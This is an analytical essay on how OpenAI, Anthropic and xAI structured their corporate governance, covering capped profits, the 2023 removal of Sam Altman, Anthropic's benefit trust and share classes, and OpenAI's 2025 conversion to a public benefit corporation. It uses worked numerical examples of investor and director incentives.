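In the delayed-model example, a cap can work as OpenAI hoped. Suppose an early investor put in $10 million under a cap of 100 times and now has a claim to 12% of the lab, which is worth $10 billion. That share is worth $1.2 billion, but the investor can receive only $1 billion, and the rest goes to the nonprofit. Delaying the model reduces the lab's value to $9.7 billion and the 12% share to $1.164 billion, which is still above the cap. The nonprofit bears the whole $36 million loss, so the investor has no financial reason to oppose the tests.

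Weiss describes a hypothetical case in which a cap has the opposite effect. Romeo and Juliette each own half of Alpha, an AI startup they expect to sell for $100 million, and either can veto a decision about safety. Only Romeo's payout is capped. Alpha's managers propose a safety feature that would benefit the public. It has a 50% chance of raising the sale price to $120 million, because it would reduce the risk of lawsuits, and a 50% chance of lowering the price to $90 million, because it might not pay for itself.

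The feature raises the expected price to $105 million, so Juliette's half gains $2.5 million on average and she supports it. Whether Romeo supports it depends on his cap.

| Romeo's cap | His payout without the feature | His payout if the price falls | His payout if the price rises | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $0 |
| $50 million | $50 million | $45 million | $50 million | −$2.5 million |
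| $500 million | $50 million | $45 million | $60 million | +$2.5 million |

With a $500 million cap, Romeo has the same incentives as Juliette. With a $5 million cap, he is indifferent, so even a little concern for the public would lead him to support the feature. With a $50 million cap, about what he already expects to receive, he bears half of any loss but gets none of the gain. He then vetoes the feature, which would benefit both the company and society, unless he cares enough about the public to accept an average loss of $2.5 million.

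Like investors whose returns are capped, lenders prefer financial caution, because a borrower's success doesn't increase what it owes them. Weiss argues that financial caution differs from caution about AI. Spending on safety can be a gamble for the company, and a capped investor may not want to take it.

The example works only if the cap is close to the expected payout and Romeo has a veto, which the investors in OpenAI LP apparently lacked. With a cap as high as 100 times the investment, the more common criticism was that it would never affect anyone. An investor whose stake is worth far less than the cap has almost the same incentives as an ordinary stockholder.

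A cap also does not limit the benefits an investor receives in other ways. Weiss points out that large technology companies often invest in AI startups to get early access to their technology or to sell them computing power. Deals that included corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI startups in 2023 through mid-October. In a survey of 79 corporate venture capital units, only 11% put financial goals ahead of strategic ones.

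Microsoft could use OpenAI's models in its own products, and OpenAI's work increased demand for Microsoft's computing services. The cap limited neither benefit. Weiss gives a similar example involving Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The press reported that OpenAI was doing business, or discussing it, with companies in which Altman had a stake, including the fusion energy startup Helion.

### The board removes Sam Altman

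On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. The directors said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

They had the legal power to do this because they controlled the company that managed the partnership and the LLC. They owed no duty to maximize investors' returns, so a lawsuit over lost profits would have had little chance of success.

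The directors faced other kinds of pressure. Microsoft announced that Altman would join it to lead a new AI team. Almost all OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him, and some investors considered writing their holdings down to zero. Within five days Altman was chief executive again. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed with two new members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

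The evidence is mixed on whether these events were a fight between safety and profit, as people often describe them. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had prompted Altman's removal (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, not about slowing the company's work. However, The New York Times reported that some directors wanted to balance growth with safety and thought Altman was too focused on expansion.

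Aprill and colleagues suggest that the two explanations overlap. Directors who can't get reliable information from the chief executive also can't tell whether the company is pursuing its mission. They argue that if the reports were right, the directors were doing their duty when they acted, even if they misjudged Altman. They also conclude that Altman had gathered so much power in the company and in Silicon Valley that he, not the board, was in charge.

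The employees' motives are also in dispute. Before the dismissal, OpenAI had been discussing a sale of existing shares at a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion, so many employees stood to make a great deal of money if the company stayed intact. Aprill and colleagues write that the protest letter might have meant more if its signers had not had this interest. OpenAI denies that they acted out of greed and says there is no reason to doubt that their support was genuine. Either motive could have led employees to sign, so the letter can't show which mattered more. In either case, employees still cared whether the company survived, despite the caps on their returns.

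The episode is an imperfect test of a mission-first structure, because nobody asked the directors to release a dangerous model and they may have handled the dismissal badly. But it shows that a board can have undisputed legal control, no duty to maximize returns and no stockholders able to vote it out, and still be unable to enforce its most important personnel decision.

Over the following months, OpenAI responded by appointing five new independent directors, tightening its conflict-of-interest policy and setting up a whistleblower hotline. Microsoft received a nonvoting observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024. OpenAI kept the same basic structure until October 2025, when, as OpenAI's *Our structure* records, the for-profit business became a PBC.

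None of these changes made OpenAI less dependent on its staff or on Microsoft, which had reportedly committed over $13 billion to it by 2024.

### When a public-minded board gives in

A director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have wanted to reverse the decision and bring Altman back. If almost everyone had left, possibly for Microsoft, the nonprofit would have controlled a nearly empty company while much the same people built AI under an ordinary profit-seeking corporation.

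Weiss uses a numerical example to explain why even a perfectly public-minded controller may yield to someone who cares only about money. A startup with one product is about to run out of cash. A safety feature would add 10 units to the product's net value to society but make it somewhat less profitable. The startup's only investor threatens to stop all funding unless the startup releases the product at once, without the feature. If the startup closes, the product's value to society is 0.

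The controller always picks the option that is best for society. The table shows what happens with three different products.

| Product's value to society without the feature | Value with the feature | Result if the investor makes no threat | Result if the investor makes the threat | Cost of the threat to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | No release: 0 | Startup closes: 0 | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Release with the feature: 5 | Startup closes: 0 | 5 |
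| 5 | 15 | Release with the feature: 15 | Release without the feature: 5 | 10 |

The threat does the most damage when the product is already fairly good. The controller would rather release a product worth 5 without the safety feature than close the startup and get 0, so it gives in, and society loses the 10 units the feature would have added. When the product would be harmful without the feature, the controller refuses and the startup closes.

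Changing the controller's fiduciary duties would not prevent this loss. A duty to put the mission first would require the controller to give in when the unsafe version is worth 5, since 5 is better for the mission than 0. According to Weiss, only a controller determined to minimize risk whatever the consequences would refuse, and that controller would deprive society of some products that do more good than harm.

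The example assumes that the investor would carry out its threat even though it would lose its own investment. A controller who could convincingly refuse ever to release the product without the feature might make the investor back down and get the full 15. But a controller known to care about the public would find it hard to be convincing, because the investor can see that the controller would rather have 5 than nothing. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had even less reason to think that employees threatening to leave were bluffing, because Microsoft had already announced a team for Altman to lead, which gave those employees an obvious place to go.

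## Anthropic and the public benefit corporation, 2021 to 2026

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, while OpenAI was still running its business through the capped-profit partnership. Like OpenAI, they needed investors' money but wanted to be free to hold back a dangerous model. OpenAI had used a contract that put its mission first, while Anthropic's founders chose a corporation and made it a PBC so that its directors could weigh the public's interests against profit. They later gave a trust with no financial stake in the company the power to choose most of those directors.

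Anthropic's PBC status affects what its directors may consider, while its special classes of stock determine who can replace those directors. By the time Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the special stock protected it from investors far more than PBC status did.

### What the founders wanted

Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, told a Stanford audience in Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for Ethical AI* (2024) that the founders had considered a nonprofit, an LLC and an ordinary corporation. They chose a PBC because it could issue equity and sell products like any other company, while leaving them "somewhat legally protected from shareholder lawsuits". She said the protection was not perfect, but it would help if Anthropic held back a future model, such as Claude 7, because it doubted the model was safe enough. Stockholders who disliked that decision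 would be a much bigger risk in an ordinary corporation, she said.

In an interview given while Anthropic was still only doing research, Amodei had made the stronger claim that if profit and benefit to the world conflicted, the law would require the company to put the benefit first. Delaware's statute doesn't go that far, because it lets a PBC's board strike a balance that favors profit. She also said that the form helped set investors' and employees' expectations. That reason is more convincing, because anyone who buys stock in a PBC has notice that its directors may give up some profit.

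The risk of a lawsuit was also smaller than the Claude 7 example implies. Directors of an ordinary corporation could usually hold back one model without legal trouble, unless they said on the record that they expected stockholders to lose money overall. Anthropic's leaders talk about the dangers of AI far more openly than most executives discuss their products' risks, so a legal form that lets directors be candid about their reasons was more useful to them than to most.

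Anthropic's founders didn't expect safety and profit to conflict often. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, describes the founders' reasoning. They believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales, and that laws and social norms did not yet restrain AI companies as they restrain makers of other powerful technologies. If the founders were right that safety and profit usually go together, an ordinary corporation would have served them well most of the time. They designed Anthropic's structure for the cases where the two conflict.

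### Freedom without pressure

Anthropic criticized the PBC form in 2023 in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which describes how directors normally answer to stockholders, who alone can elect, remove and sue them. Companies also often pay directors in stock, so directors gain when the share price rises. These pressures push directors toward stockholders' financial interests, even when the law allows them to consider other interests.

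Anthropic thought this did little harm in most industries. Customers, workers and suppliers deal with a company directly, so they can bargain for a better price or refuse to deal with it. The general public can't bargain in this way over externalities, which are the effects of a transaction on people who took no part in it, such as pollution. Anthropic expected AI's externalities to be unusually large, from threats to national security to major improvements in health.

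PBC status allows directors to consider how their decisions affect the public, but gives the public no power over the directors. Anthropic described it as giving directors legal latitude without making them accountable to the public.

In the delayed-model example, the directors of a PBC may wait for the tests even though waiting will cost stockholders $300 million. But those stockholders can vote the directors out at the next election. If the directors release the model instead, the outsiders who bear the extra $1 billion of expected harm can't vote against them or sue them as directors. Directors who want to keep their seats therefore have a reason to release the model, and the balancing duty doesn't remove it.

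Anthropic wanted the trust to be a counterweight in rare decisions with very large consequences. It hoped the trust would give the company's leaders a reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against theft by foreign governments, when being first to market would be more profitable. It did not expect the trust to intervene in daily business or ordinary commercial strategy.

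### A stockholder with no money at stake

Anthropic's first investment documents, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee". The committee would not elect a director until 2023, so the company used the time to revise the plan with outside lawyers. When it closed its Series C investment round in 2023, it amended its charter to create Class T stock and gave all of it to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The stock has almost no financial value, but it carries the right to elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors.

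The trustees could at first elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that they would elect a majority within four years. It also created a board seat for the investors in that round and later ones. Anthropic phased in the trustees' power because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an experimental design and thought a young company worked better with fewer people to consult.

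Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a purpose trust, a form Delaware law allows. It exists to achieve a goal, whereas an ordinary trust holds property for particular people, such as a child who will inherit it. The LTBT's goal matches Anthropic's. Its trustees must use their powers to see that the company responsibly balances stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the public benefit in its charter. That public benefit is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly so that humanity benefits in the long run.

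The trustees' duty is therefore weaker than the one OpenAI's investors accepted in 2019, which put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. LTBT trustees who gave commercial success a great deal of weight could probably choose directors who agreed without breaching their duty. The trust matters mainly because it lets people who gain nothing when the stock rises choose directors.

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, and each serves a one-year term. Before appointing anyone, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. They can ask the company for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to their purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense far out of proportion to the benefit.

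The trustees also get advance notice of some major decisions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer who studied the charter, gives two examples: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. Notice doesn't give the trustees a veto, so to stop a decision they would have to persuade the board or replace some of its members in time.

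If the trustees neglect their duty, Anthropic can enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company for long enough. People whom an unsafe model might hurt have no such right. Anthropic has solved half of the problem it described in 2023, since most of its directors now answer to trustees who don't stand to profit. But those trustees still answer to one another, the company and its stockholders.

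### How to overrule the trust

A trust that nobody could change might lock in a bad design, while a trust that stockholders could easily abolish would protect nothing. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to amend the arrangement:

- The trustees and the stockholders can agree to a change.
- The trustees and Anthropic's directors could agree to a change without the stockholders, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
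- A large enough majority of stockholders can make a change without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic called the third route a "failsafe". The required majority increased as the trust's powers grew, on the theory that the company would have more experience by then and the stakes would be higher.

The trust's power to act against investors' wishes depended on the size of that majority. If the holders of 60% of the stock could overrule the trustees, a few large investors might manage it with the founders' help. At 90%, almost any substantial group could block the attempt. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, raised this problem. More than three years after announcing the trust, Anthropic had still not published the trust agreement. In early October 2026, loops found nothing in the charter that let stockholders override the trust and concluded that the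 mechanism must be in that agreement.

The trust was also slow to use its full powers. Anthropic's board had seven seats by then. The trust could fill four, but one had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, to the other three. The remaining directors, whom the trust had not elected, were Daniela Amodei; her brother Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; and Yasmin Razavi, the investors' representative.

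If the board had split along those lines, the vote would have been a three-to-three tie, which the charter let the chief executive break unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust was entitled to appoint a majority but didn't have one until the trustees filled the seat, which they could have done at any time.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic sold 980 million shares in its November 2026 offering, almost all of them newly issued (Vonk, 2026, *Anthropic goes public*). After the first day of trading, the company was worth $1.75 trillion (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, Associated Press). Anthropic had arranged its stock so that institutional investors couldn't vote its directors out, although thousands of them would normally be able to at a company of that size.

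Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, describes the company's structure as novel and sets out five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the votes on general matters | Full |
| **N** | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
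| **F** | An LLC whose members are the seven co-founders (a single share) | 50.1% of the votes on general matters | None |
| **T** | The LTBT (a single share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| **E** | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The trust chooses four of the seven directors. The co-founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so they decide general votes, including the election of the other three directors. New stock can't dilute that percentage, so they would keep it even if Anthropic doubled its number of shares.

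Figures in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) show how far the share structure separates control from ownership. Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 1.7 billion together. Anthropic placed 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, in its own charitable fund. This implies a total of around 17 billion shares, of which the co-founders own about a tenth. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the general vote.

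The co-founders can use this power only if most of them agree on how to vote their single share. Otherwise, its votes follow the split among Class A stockholders. The share disappears if the LLC has fewer than three of the seven co-founders for 90 days. Class T has no expiry date, so the trust would then be the most powerful stockholder.

Ordinary stockholders would still not be in charge. Once the co-founders' share is gone, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A staggered board like this slows a hostile takeover because a buyer can't replace all the directors at one meeting. Anthropic also planned for someone who doesn't share its mission getting hold of the Class T stock. Even then, the directors would have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

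Holders of Anthropic's Class N stock, including Amazon and Google, cannot vote in its elections. Amazon and Google supply the company with computing power as well as money. Their shares generally convert to voting Class A stock only if they sell or transfer them to an unaffiliated party. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%.

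These partners may still have influence without votes. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic held back a profitable model and missed a target, it could lose money it had counted on. Microsoft had no vote over OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2023 either, but its offer to hire Altman helped reverse the board's decision to fire him. Anthropic is in a stronger position than OpenAI was then, because it has more than one large supplier and plenty of cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before the offering, but its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

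Founders can keep this kind of control without PBC status. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Ordinary corporations such as Meta have long given their founders extra votes. An ordinary corporation could also issue a share like Class T, since Delaware lets a charter give one class the right to elect some of the directors. But the directors a trust elected this way would still have to run the company for its stockholders.

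### What a public stockholder can still do

In a passage of the filing that Lichtenberg quotes, Anthropic warned investors that Class A stockholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. It also gave the risks of its governance structure their own heading in the risk factors section.

Class A stockholders can still vote, and their votes could matter in two situations. If the co-founders are deadlocked, the Class A votes decide how the co-founders' share counts. After that share disappears, Class A stockholders will have the main say over the directors the trust doesn't choose.

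The listing also made it much easier for stockholders to sue over the balancing duty. In a private PBC they need a 2% stake, which would be worth $35 billion in a company valued at $1.75 trillion. Now that Anthropic is listed, they need only $2 million of stock, or about 24,100 shares at the offering price of $83. Many pension funds and some wealthy individuals could meet that requirement.

Winning would be much harder, because the statute protects PBC directors who are informed and disinterested, whether a stockholder thinks Anthropic too cautious or too reckless. Cases involving self-dealing would probably be stronger. If the co-founders used their votes to sell the company something they owned at an inflated price, directors with a stake in the deal would lose that protection.

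Stockholders can also consult Anthropic's Public Benefit Report (Anthropic, 2026). The company has promised a new one every year, which is more than Delaware requires. In the report, Anthropic assesses itself against five aims, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits with everyone, and the trust adds a commentary at the end. Because Anthropic chose the aims and judged its own progress, the report is weaker evidence than an outside audit, but a stockholder or journalist can compare it with what the company does.

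Finally, stockholders can sell their shares. If many sold at once, the price would fall, reducing the value of employees' stock and making it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. No class of stock protects a company from that pressure, and the pressure matters more to a business that expects to keep spending heavily on computing power.

### Protection for the mission or for the founders

Anthropic presents these arrangements as protection for its mission. It wrote in the filing, in a passage Reuters quoted, that the co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". On this view, ordinary stockholders would eventually push the company to release models faster. Someone has to be able to refuse, and the people who left OpenAI because they wanted a stronger commitment to safety are a reasonable choice. They also have less to gain than most controlling stockholders if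 they do give away 80% of their stakes.

A more skeptical reading is that a small group of founders has raised tens of billions of dollars from the public while giving up very little control. Investors can't remove the co-founders as a group. Nasdaq normally expects a listed company to put independent directors in charge of nominations, but exempts a "controlled company" such as Anthropic. Reuters reported that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, according to Rijo.

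Both readings fit the documents, since rules that stop investors from forcing a careful founder to speed up also stop them from forcing a careless one to slow down. The trust is therefore the only body inside the company with the formal power to restrain its founders, and an ordinary company under its founders' control has no such body. The trust can replace a majority of the board, which could then dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive.

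There are reasons to doubt that the trust would use this power. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of" the trustees. The founders helped choose the first trustees, which could preserve the mission or make the trust less independent. Frazier also found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly gave the board the final say on whether to release a powerful but possibly dangerous model.

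The trustees' backgrounds have also changed. The original five included Paul Christiano, who founded an AI safety research group. In October 2026 the trust had four members: Neil Buddy Shah, a global health executive and the only one left from the original group; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. All have held responsible positions, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees without AI safety expertise would depend more on Anthropic's staff to tell them when a model was dangerous.

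Mowshowitz also read the filing to mean that the co-founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That would replace the old danger of investors uniting against the trustees with one that resembles the employee revolt at OpenAI in November 2023. In a similar dispute at Anthropic, employees who sided with the founders might not need to threaten anything, because they could help outvote the trust.

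Whether this is a flaw depends on whose judgment one trusts. Employees know more about the models than the trustees do, and many joined Anthropic because of its mission. But most also own stock or hope to, so they could lose money if a dispute delays a profitable product. The founders and employees might overrule the trustees after the trustees had made a mistake, or after they had correctly decided that the company was going too fast.

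Strong formal protection also doesn't prove that a company is careful. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as Huamani reported. The law gave Anthropic's directors ample freedom to go more slowly, and Coxon's complaint was about how the company used that freedom.

### A delay announced to stockholders

Eleven days after the listing, Dario Amodei disclosed in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the essay as a sequel to one from September that called for slower AI development.

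The delay affected pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage. Anthropic had postponed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and to prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

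The announcement surprised anyone who had relied on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing a month earlier. He had concluded that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would otherwise not slow down until the rest of the industry joined in.

The board of an ordinary corporation could almost certainly have made the same decision. Stockholders have a direct interest in protecting a valuable model from theft, and customers pay for models that behave as they should. The delay would also need to achieve little to pay for itself. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the new model would have increased revenue by 10%, a six-week delay would cost roughly $0.8 billion in revenue.

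Suppose that theft of the model would reduce Anthropic's market value by 5%, or about $88 billion. If six weeks of extra security work made the theft one percentage point less likely, it would save stockholders an expected $0.9 billion. The 10%, the 5% and the one percentage point are invented, and the delay could cost much more if customers moved to a competitor and stayed. But directors who honestly believed numbers like these would be serving their stockholders by waiting, and a court would not check their calculations.

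An ordinary corporation could have published nearly the same explanation. Amodei conceded that the delay hurt Anthropic competitively, but he did not say in that passage that stockholders would be worse off overall. Companies often accept a loss now to avoid a larger one later. A cautious lawyer might have added a sentence about protecting the company's long-term value, but the explanation would probably have needed no other change.

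On the day of the listing, Amodei told CNBC that Anthropic could drive at 200 miles an hour but might choose 90 and use the rest of its capacity to build models "in the right way", Huamani reported. The chief executive of an ordinary corporation could say that too, but only if the directors believed a slower pace would be better for stockholders in the end, which a PBC's directors don't have to believe.

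The delay is weak evidence about the trust, because Anthropic's chief executive supported it and the trustees didn't have to force it. It is better evidence that the people in control were willing to make some sacrifice. Critics thought they should sacrifice much more. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement.

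Lifland's response also quotes Amodei, who wrote that he considered a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, and believed that companies could build AI safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he wrote, "we would stop". Keeping that promise would test the legal form much more than a six-week delay.

Suppose a developer's directors believe its next model has a 90% chance of making the company worth $3 trillion and a 10% chance of causing a disaster that kills millions of people and leaves the company worthless. If they stop developing new models and sell the existing ones, the company will be worth $0.5 trillion. Going ahead gives the company an expected value of $2.7 trillion, more than five times as much.

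Directors of an ordinary corporation who believed those figures would have no reason based on stockholder value to stop. Some of the people who died might own its stock, but directors owe their duties to stockholders only as investors. If the law prohibited releasing such a model, the directors would have to stop. Otherwise, they could stop only by breaching their duty or by giving a business reason they did not really believe.

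Anthropic's directors could stop and give the real reason. The statute doesn't clearly require them to stop. But if they went ahead, this might be one of the rare cases where a PBC's board could lose in court, because a judge might find that no sensible person would approve a one-in-ten chance of killing millions. Since the listing, anyone with $2 million of Anthropic's stock could bring the case, but they would have to do it in time.

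## OpenAI and xAI change their legal form, 2024 to 2026

By choosing a PBC over an ordinary corporation, Anthropic's founders gave its directors more freedom to protect the public. OpenAI, by contrast, moved to a PBC in October 2025 from an LLC whose operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. The PBC statute alone only requires directors to balance the two. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made OpenAI keep putting the mission first in decisions about safety and security, but not in the rest of its business.

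Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, dropped its public benefit status in 2024. It had no nonprofit parent, so no attorney general had a charity to protect.

### Why OpenAI left the LLC

In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors. According to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business, with shares and no caps on profits. OpenAI was losing money and planned to raise far more, so it had strong reasons to comply.

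OpenAI (2024) gave its reasons that December. In 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI, but by 2024 major companies were putting hundreds of billions into AI. OpenAI wrote that investors at that scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained that its structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people who would finance the mission, a restriction it had presented as a safeguard in 2019.

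In a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published in May, Altman also argued that the caps had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". Competition makes it less likely that any one company will earn enough to reach a very high cap. The caps would then seldom have cost investors anything, so investors would have had little reason to insist on removing them. Investors may still have wanted them removed because they disliked the complexity or saw a real chance of reaching the caps.

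Only some of these aims required a new legal form. OpenAI could have removed the caps by amending the operating agreement. It needed a corporation to offer ordinary stock. PBC status wasn't necessary for that, but it was the part of the plan that served the mission.

### The first plan and the objection to it

Under OpenAI's December 2024 plan, the PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would no longer control it. The nonprofit would receive shares in the PBC at a fair valuation and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

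Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review in October 2024, after news of the plan came out. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Jennings worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, because OpenAI holds charitable assets in California.

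Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) urged both officials to stop the plan. It cited Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress that nonprofit control, capped profits and a duty to the mission kept OpenAI focused on its purpose. It also objected that only stockholders could sue over a PBC's mission.

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it made the decision after talking with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. The LLC would still become a PBC and remove its profit caps.

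A week later, Not For Private Gain argued that control of this kind was not enough. By default, a PBC would have neither the LLC's mission-first contract nor the nonprofit as its manager. Its directors would owe the same balancing duty whether the nonprofit or investors had elected them. The nonprofit could vote out directors if it disagreed with their decisions, but it could not tell them what to do. The new directors would face the same facts under the same duty, so they might feel bound to make the same choice.

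In the delayed-model example, suppose the company's directors want to release the model tomorrow and the nonprofit's board wants to finish the tests. In the LLC, the nonprofit controls the manager, so it can order the tests. In a PBC with no special terms, it has to replace the directors and hope that the new ones decide differently, and the model might be on sale by then.

The campaign was right about power and speed, but its point about replacement directors is weaker. The PBC statute does not set how much weight directors must give to profit or mission, so new directors who cared more about the mission could lawfully decide to wait, and the nonprofit could look for such directors. The threat of dismissal might also change the first board's mind. However, the nonprofit would have no legal complaint against informed directors who gave profit more weight than it wanted.

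The attorneys general would lose power along with the nonprofit. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose* warned that they might end up giving orders to a nonprofit that could not carry them out. Not For Private Gain asked them to make OpenAI include a duty to put the mission first in the PBC's charter. It also asked for stronger powers for the nonprofit or another way to enforce that duty.

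### The attorneys general's terms

OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. Both attorneys general agreed not to object, in return for a list of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these main terms, and Delaware obtained similar ones:

- The foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. These rights come with a special class of stock, Class N, which only the foundation can decide to give up.
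- The PBC's charter requires its board to consider "only the Mission" on safety and security issues. Directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".
- The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the foundation's board, can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. A contract must also give it "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.
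- The PBC needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated public benefit, sell the company or its material assets, or create most kinds of new stock that can vote on directors.
- The foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a material cut in its Class N rights.

The second term grants much of what Not For Private Gain had asked for, but only on safety and security. On those issues, it is at least as strict as the LLC's contract, which ranked the mission above profit but did not require anyone to ignore profit. On other matters, the directors have the ordinary balancing duty. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain regretted that the stricter rule did not explicitly cover other decisions where profit and mission might conflict, such as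 lobbying.

No Delaware court appears to have decided whether the rule is compatible with section 365, which requires a PBC's directors to balance three interests. OpenAI's charter requires them to disregard one of the three on safety questions. The memorandum describes the rule as consistent with section 141(a), which allows a charter to depart from the usual arrangement of management by the board. A stockholder could reply that section 365 makes no such exception for charters. The conflict may be small in practice, since a board that is free to choose the weights could give the mission nearly all the weight anyway.

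### The delayed model under OpenAI's terms

If the lab with the finished model has adopted these terms, the PBC's directors must disregard the stockholders' $300 million loss, because the release is a safety decision. They still consider the $1 billion of harm that testing would prevent, which favors waiting.

They could still argue, as under the LLC's mission-first duty, that an early release would serve the mission better than waiting.

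If the board went ahead, the foundation's safety committee could halt the release and require the tests. It could do so without showing that the model had crossed one of the company's danger thresholds, and without the foundation having to replace anyone. For this kind of decision, the committee's power addresses the objection the campaign raised in May 2025.

Under the terms, the foundation could also refuse to approve the $10.3 billion offer from the buyer that planned to skip the tests, leaving the $10 billion offer from the buyer that would finish them. It would have to notify California's attorney general before agreeing to either sale, giving the state three weeks to ask questions or go to court.

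The foundation has money at stake in these decisions. It owned 26% of OpenAI when the restructuring closed, and a 26% owner of the lab would bear $78 million of the $300 million loss. It also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant would give the foundation a reason to favor speed. The money would go to charity instead of private investors, but a director could be tempted to count it as a benefit to the mission.

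### Who can enforce the mission

The table compares the LLC with a PBC that has no special terms and with the PBC that OpenAI became.

| | LLC, until October 2025 | PBC under the statute alone | OpenAI Group PBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What comes first** | The mission | Nothing; directors balance three interests | The mission on safety and security; otherwise directors balance |
| **What the nonprofit can do about a release it considers unsafe** | Forbid it | Replace the directors, if it has enough votes | Halt it through the safety committee, or replace the directors |
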